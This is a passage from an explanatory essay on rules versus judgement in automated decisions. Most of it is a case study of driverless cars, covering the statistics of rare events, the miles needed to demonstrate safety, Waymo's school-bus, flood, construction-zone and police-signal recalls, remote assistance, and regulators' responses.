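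The comparison assumes that the model's judgement is fairly good in exceptional cases. A model trained mostly on common cases may confidently apply the usual answer to an exception. Allowing it to use judgement would then add errors in routine cases while preventing few in exceptional ones. Users can also pretend to be exceptions. If a model explains how to make a dangerous substance to anyone who claims to be a researcher, people will lie about being researchers. Under a strict prohibition, the model will sometimes refuse a real researcher, but that may be acceptable if helping the wrong person could lead to many deaths.

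Rules and judgement can also govern different parts of the same decision. The benefits office could have a strict rule that nobody's payments stop until staff have tried to contact them. A model could then weigh the evidence, such as a recently signed form, and pass the case to a clerk if it conflicts with the register. The rule would protect claimants whose files contain nothing unusual, as long as staff could not skip the call to save time.

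## Driverless cars as a worked case

Public records on driverless cars cover most of the stages described so far, from how the software learns to what regulators do when it fails. Most of them concern Waymo's taxis. The rarity of the situations involved explains only some of the failures well.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that dangerous events are so rare on the road that most driving data contain almost no information about them. Developers therefore need enormous amounts of data, and the uneventful data add noise that makes it harder to learn from the few dangerous events.

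In training, software estimates how to change a model's parameters by averaging the changes that many recorded moments suggest:

estimated change = (1/n) × Σᵢ Xᵢ

Here n is the number of moments and Xᵢ is the change suggested by moment i. Liu and Feng divide the moments into critical ones, such as crashes and near misses, and normal ones. They assume that the normal moments, taken together, suggest no change that would make the car safer. But each one still pushes the parameters a little in some direction.

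Suppose one moment in a million is critical. Each critical moment pushes a parameter by +1, which is the right direction, while each normal moment pushes it by +1 or −1 at random.

| Moments recorded | Total push from critical moments | Typical total push from normal moments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | about 32,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 1 million |

The useful push grows in proportion to the number of moments, but the random push grows only with its square root. The useful push therefore takes a trillion moments to match the random push. If the developers ignored the normal moments, the two would match after about a million.

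Liu and Feng prove more generally that ignoring the normal moments leaves the estimate unchanged on average and never increases its variance, the square of its typical error. If the size of a push doesn't depend on whether the moment is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of critical moments. If one moment in a million is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

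That condition is most plausible early in training, when the model's parameters are still close to random. Once a model drives well in ordinary traffic, normal moments should change its parameters less, so the factor of a million probably overstates the problem for a trained model.

Developers also have to recognise the critical moments. Liu and Feng point out that the model needs both crashes and near misses, because it has to learn what worked as well as what failed. Even a recording of a crash may contain a long stretch before the danger began that should be classed as normal. Feng and colleagues later applied the idea using the simulated dangerous drivers described earlier.

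All this is harder because driving scenes vary so much in weather, road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby that two critical moments may have little in common. The variance of importance sampling can also grow exponentially with the number of variables. For this reason, according to Liu and Feng, most tests that used the method covered only short scenes with few other road users.

Liu and Feng wrote in 2022 that driverless cars were still significantly less safe than human drivers. Waymo's record since then suggests that the rarity of edge cases makes safe driving hard to learn, but not impossible.

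### Miles without a death

Rarity also makes safety hard to demonstrate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance needed for 95% confidence is

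3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Showing that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Some commentators whom Liu and Feng cite wanted driverless cars to be up to 100 times safer than people, and showing that would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

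In 2016 even the first of these distances seemed unattainable. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports a company analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. At the old fatality rate, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over that distance, so deaths are still too few for a precise comparison.

Injury crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so they are more informative. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer of them than comparable human drivers. Suppose those drivers would have had 100 injury crashes and Waymo's cars had 18. Allowing for chance, the true reduction would be between about 72% and 89%. The actual crash counts over 270 million miles are probably much larger, which would narrow that range. The main uncertainty is therefore whether the human drivers were comparable, which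 Waymo judged itself. Even so, a difference this large is strong evidence that the cars are safer on average.

### School buses

In Texas, drivers approaching a school bus must stop and stay stopped while its stop signals are on. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

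The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on.

The usual rule, to keep out of a bus's way, gave the wrong result here. Waymo attributed the error to an interaction between two parts of the software. School buses are also common, and every American driving instructor knows the exception for them, so a shortage of school buses in the training data is not the obvious explanation. Waymo's pre-release tests evidently missed the problem, though more test scenes with cars waiting beside a school bus might have caught it.

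The fault also shows a weakness in counting miles. Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that every mile tests the same driver, but Waymo keeps changing its software. The fault first appeared in the August 2025 release, so no number of miles driven before then could have revealed it.

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known event. Media reports then prompted NHTSA to open a federal investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed new software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Austin's school district, which had documented 19 violations, asked the company to stop driving during school pickup and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company kept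 its cars running because it believed the software changes were sufficient. In December, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

The fix did not end the violations. The regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Violations may still have become less frequent, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months and the later period was probably longer. The inquiry will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

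### Floods, closed lanes and police officers

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mph road. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Floods are uncommon on most roads, but they are an obvious hazard to plan for.

Freeway construction zones are even easier to foresee. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* describes them as a daily feature of American freeways rather than a rarity. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, five on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

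In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

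*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. By then Waymo had plenty of its own examples to learn from, so a lack of warning cannot explain the failures. These closures may still have differed from the earlier ones in ways that affected the software.

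Rarity is a better explanation for two other incidents. The day after the three cars entered the closure, a Waymo car on another Bay Area freeway briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past a rolling roadblock that police were using to hold back traffic. In the other, a car obeyed an officer's hand signals at an intersection until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating the software for such intersections on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

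The incident with the officer resembles Koopman's example of the construction worker holding a stop sign. Officers, intersections and blocked views are all familiar, but the combination calls for a different response. The incident also involves an exception to written rules. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to ignore normal traffic laws and follow instructions.

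In the flood and the school bus incidents behind the first recall, the software seems to have detected the important object but chosen the wrong response, a problem better cameras would not fix. Waymo's recall reports don't describe its training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether more training examples would have prevented these errors.

### Operating limits

Developers can also keep a car away from situations it handles badly. Waymo describes its system as Level 4, an industry category for cars that do all the driving, but only in certain areas or conditions. Changing those limits is often faster than changing how the car drives.

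| Problem | First known event | First change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Tighter limits on where and when cars drive | Same day |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Limits on freeway driving | At least 9 days |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | New software | 44 days |

After the flood incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. These limits required no new driving behaviour, which would have taken time to develop and test. They were meant to be temporary, and NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

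Limits work well when someone can predict where an exception will occur. Forecasters can warn of floods and road agencies can announce planned closures, but nobody can predict where or when an officer will disappear behind a van. If the exact place is unpredictable, the limit has to cover much more than the exception. Waymo, for example, gave up all freeway driving to avoid closed lanes in November.

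Limiting when a car drives itself can also turn an unusual situation into the normal one. Schmidt and colleagues mention a classification of driving scenes that treats traffic jams as an anomaly, although some less automated cars from BMW and Daimler drive themselves only in traffic jams. Developers of such a system can collect data and run tests almost entirely in traffic jams.

### Remote assistance

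When Waymo's software cannot determine what it has detected, it can send the question to a remote assistance worker, who gives information or advice but does not steer the car.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how this can go wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The system sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

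The software had stopped the car and referred the right question to a worker, who answered it incorrectly. The investigators have not yet determined why. Research on automation bias and rare targets offers possible explanations, but the worker may simply have had a poor view of the bus.

The software could require stronger evidence before acting on such an answer. Suppose that, on the car's own evidence, the bus is equally likely to be loading or not, and that remote workers answer wrongly 1% of the time. After a "No", there is still a 1% chance that the bus is loading. If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should move only when that chance is below about 0.1%, so it should wait and ask a second person.

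Remote assistance can also fail when too many cars need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person for confirmation. So many requests arrived together that some cars held up traffic while they waited for answers. Power cuts are rare but foreseeable. The company said it would give the software more information about them so that cars could proceed more decisively.

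Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, each of which normally sends remote staff one question an hour, and each question takes 30 seconds to answer. Nine people can handle the work. If a power cut raises the rate to 20 questions an hour per car, the company needs 167 people. A staffing plan based on average demand would fail when people most needed it.

### Regulators

The federal regulator, NHTSA, does not approve driving software before companies use it. It investigates suspected defects and can press for a recall, which for a driverless fleet usually means a software update or tighter operating limits. A recall also creates a public record, and NHTSA then requires eight quarterly and three annual progress reports. The National Transportation Safety Board can only recommend changes. Austin's school district had even less power and could only ask Waymo to stop driving at certain hours.

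California can act faster because a company needs the state's permission to run driverless cars. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar its cars from freeways. A spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

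The order applied only in California. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then voluntarily stopped freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. At the end of the month, it still had no software remedy for the closed-lane problem, and its interim remedy was to stay off freeways.

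Regulators who respond to incidents do not need to foresee them, which helps when new kinds keep appearing. But each recall covers a narrowly defined defect. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts six Waymo recalls by June 2026, including some for collisions with chains, gates and utility poles and for problems with towed vehicles. The two recalls in November brought the total to at least eight.

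Koopman's comparison of the two worlds suggests that fixing defects one at a time works only if there are not too many kinds of defect. Waymo's record is too short to show whether that is the case. But two known problems returned after a fix, which suggests that the fixes were tested on situations too similar to the original incidents. Regulators could require a company to test each fix on many variations, such as closures marked with cones, signs or parked police cars. Developers can already generate such scenes in simulation.

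### Average safety or a standard for exceptions

Supporters of driverless cars can reasonably argue that average safety matters most. If comparable human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes, Waymo's cars would have about 180, based on the company's figures. Keeping the cars off the road until they handled every exception could result in as many as 820 more injury crashes.

Human drivers make many of the same mistakes. In the Austin incident in January, five other vehicles passed the school bus while it was loading. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally. In Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, the company's safety chief cited its strong record with pedestrians but accepted that the cars should have behaved better.

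An average based on injuries leaves out some important failures, though. The 11 incidents in closed lanes that autumn put road workers in danger but injured nobody, so they added nothing to the injury rate. The average could also improve because passengers and other drivers are safer, even as the risk rises for smaller groups such as road workers and children getting off a bus. Worst-group results would reveal that increase.

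Critics can add that driverless cars make the same mistake together. Suppose ten cars approach a confusing lane closure, and each has a 2% chance of entering it. If ten people drive them and err independently, the chance that three or more enter is about 0.09%. If all ten cars run the same software and respond identically, that chance is 2%, more than 20 times as high. The average number of cars that enter is the same in both cases, but a road crew that can handle one stray car may not be able to handle ten.

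Three Waymo cars entered the same closure on one day, and seven entered closed lanes on another, which is hard to explain as independent mistakes. Driverless cars still do not respond identically, because they approach from different positions and in different traffic. Human drivers also copy each other, as perhaps happened in Austin, where another car followed the Waymo past the bus.

Shared software also makes errors easier to correct. Once Waymo had a fix ready for the school-bus fault, it updated more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks. No government could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. This advantage depends on the fix working, and the later school-bus and closed-lane incidents put that in doubt.

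Average safety is a good basis for deciding whether driverless cars should be on the road at all. Evidence about exceptions is more useful for deciding where and when they may drive. A company whose cars handle exceptions badly in one place can still be allowed to operate elsewhere. California's order, for example, barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep driving on city streets.

Such limits have a drawback, because some passengers will make the same trip with a human driver. If Waymo's cars are also much safer than human drivers on freeways, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. The 82% figure is weak evidence of freeway safety because it covers all of the company's driving, and Waymo had offered freeway rides for only eight months of the period, with interruptions. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, adds that these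 rides were available in only five of its operating areas.

A narrower rule might prevent some of the repeated errors with less disruption while engineers work on a fix. As soon as one car enters a closed lane, the company could automatically keep the rest of the fleet off that stretch of road until a person has checked it. This would not protect workers from the first car, and it would fail if nobody detected the error.
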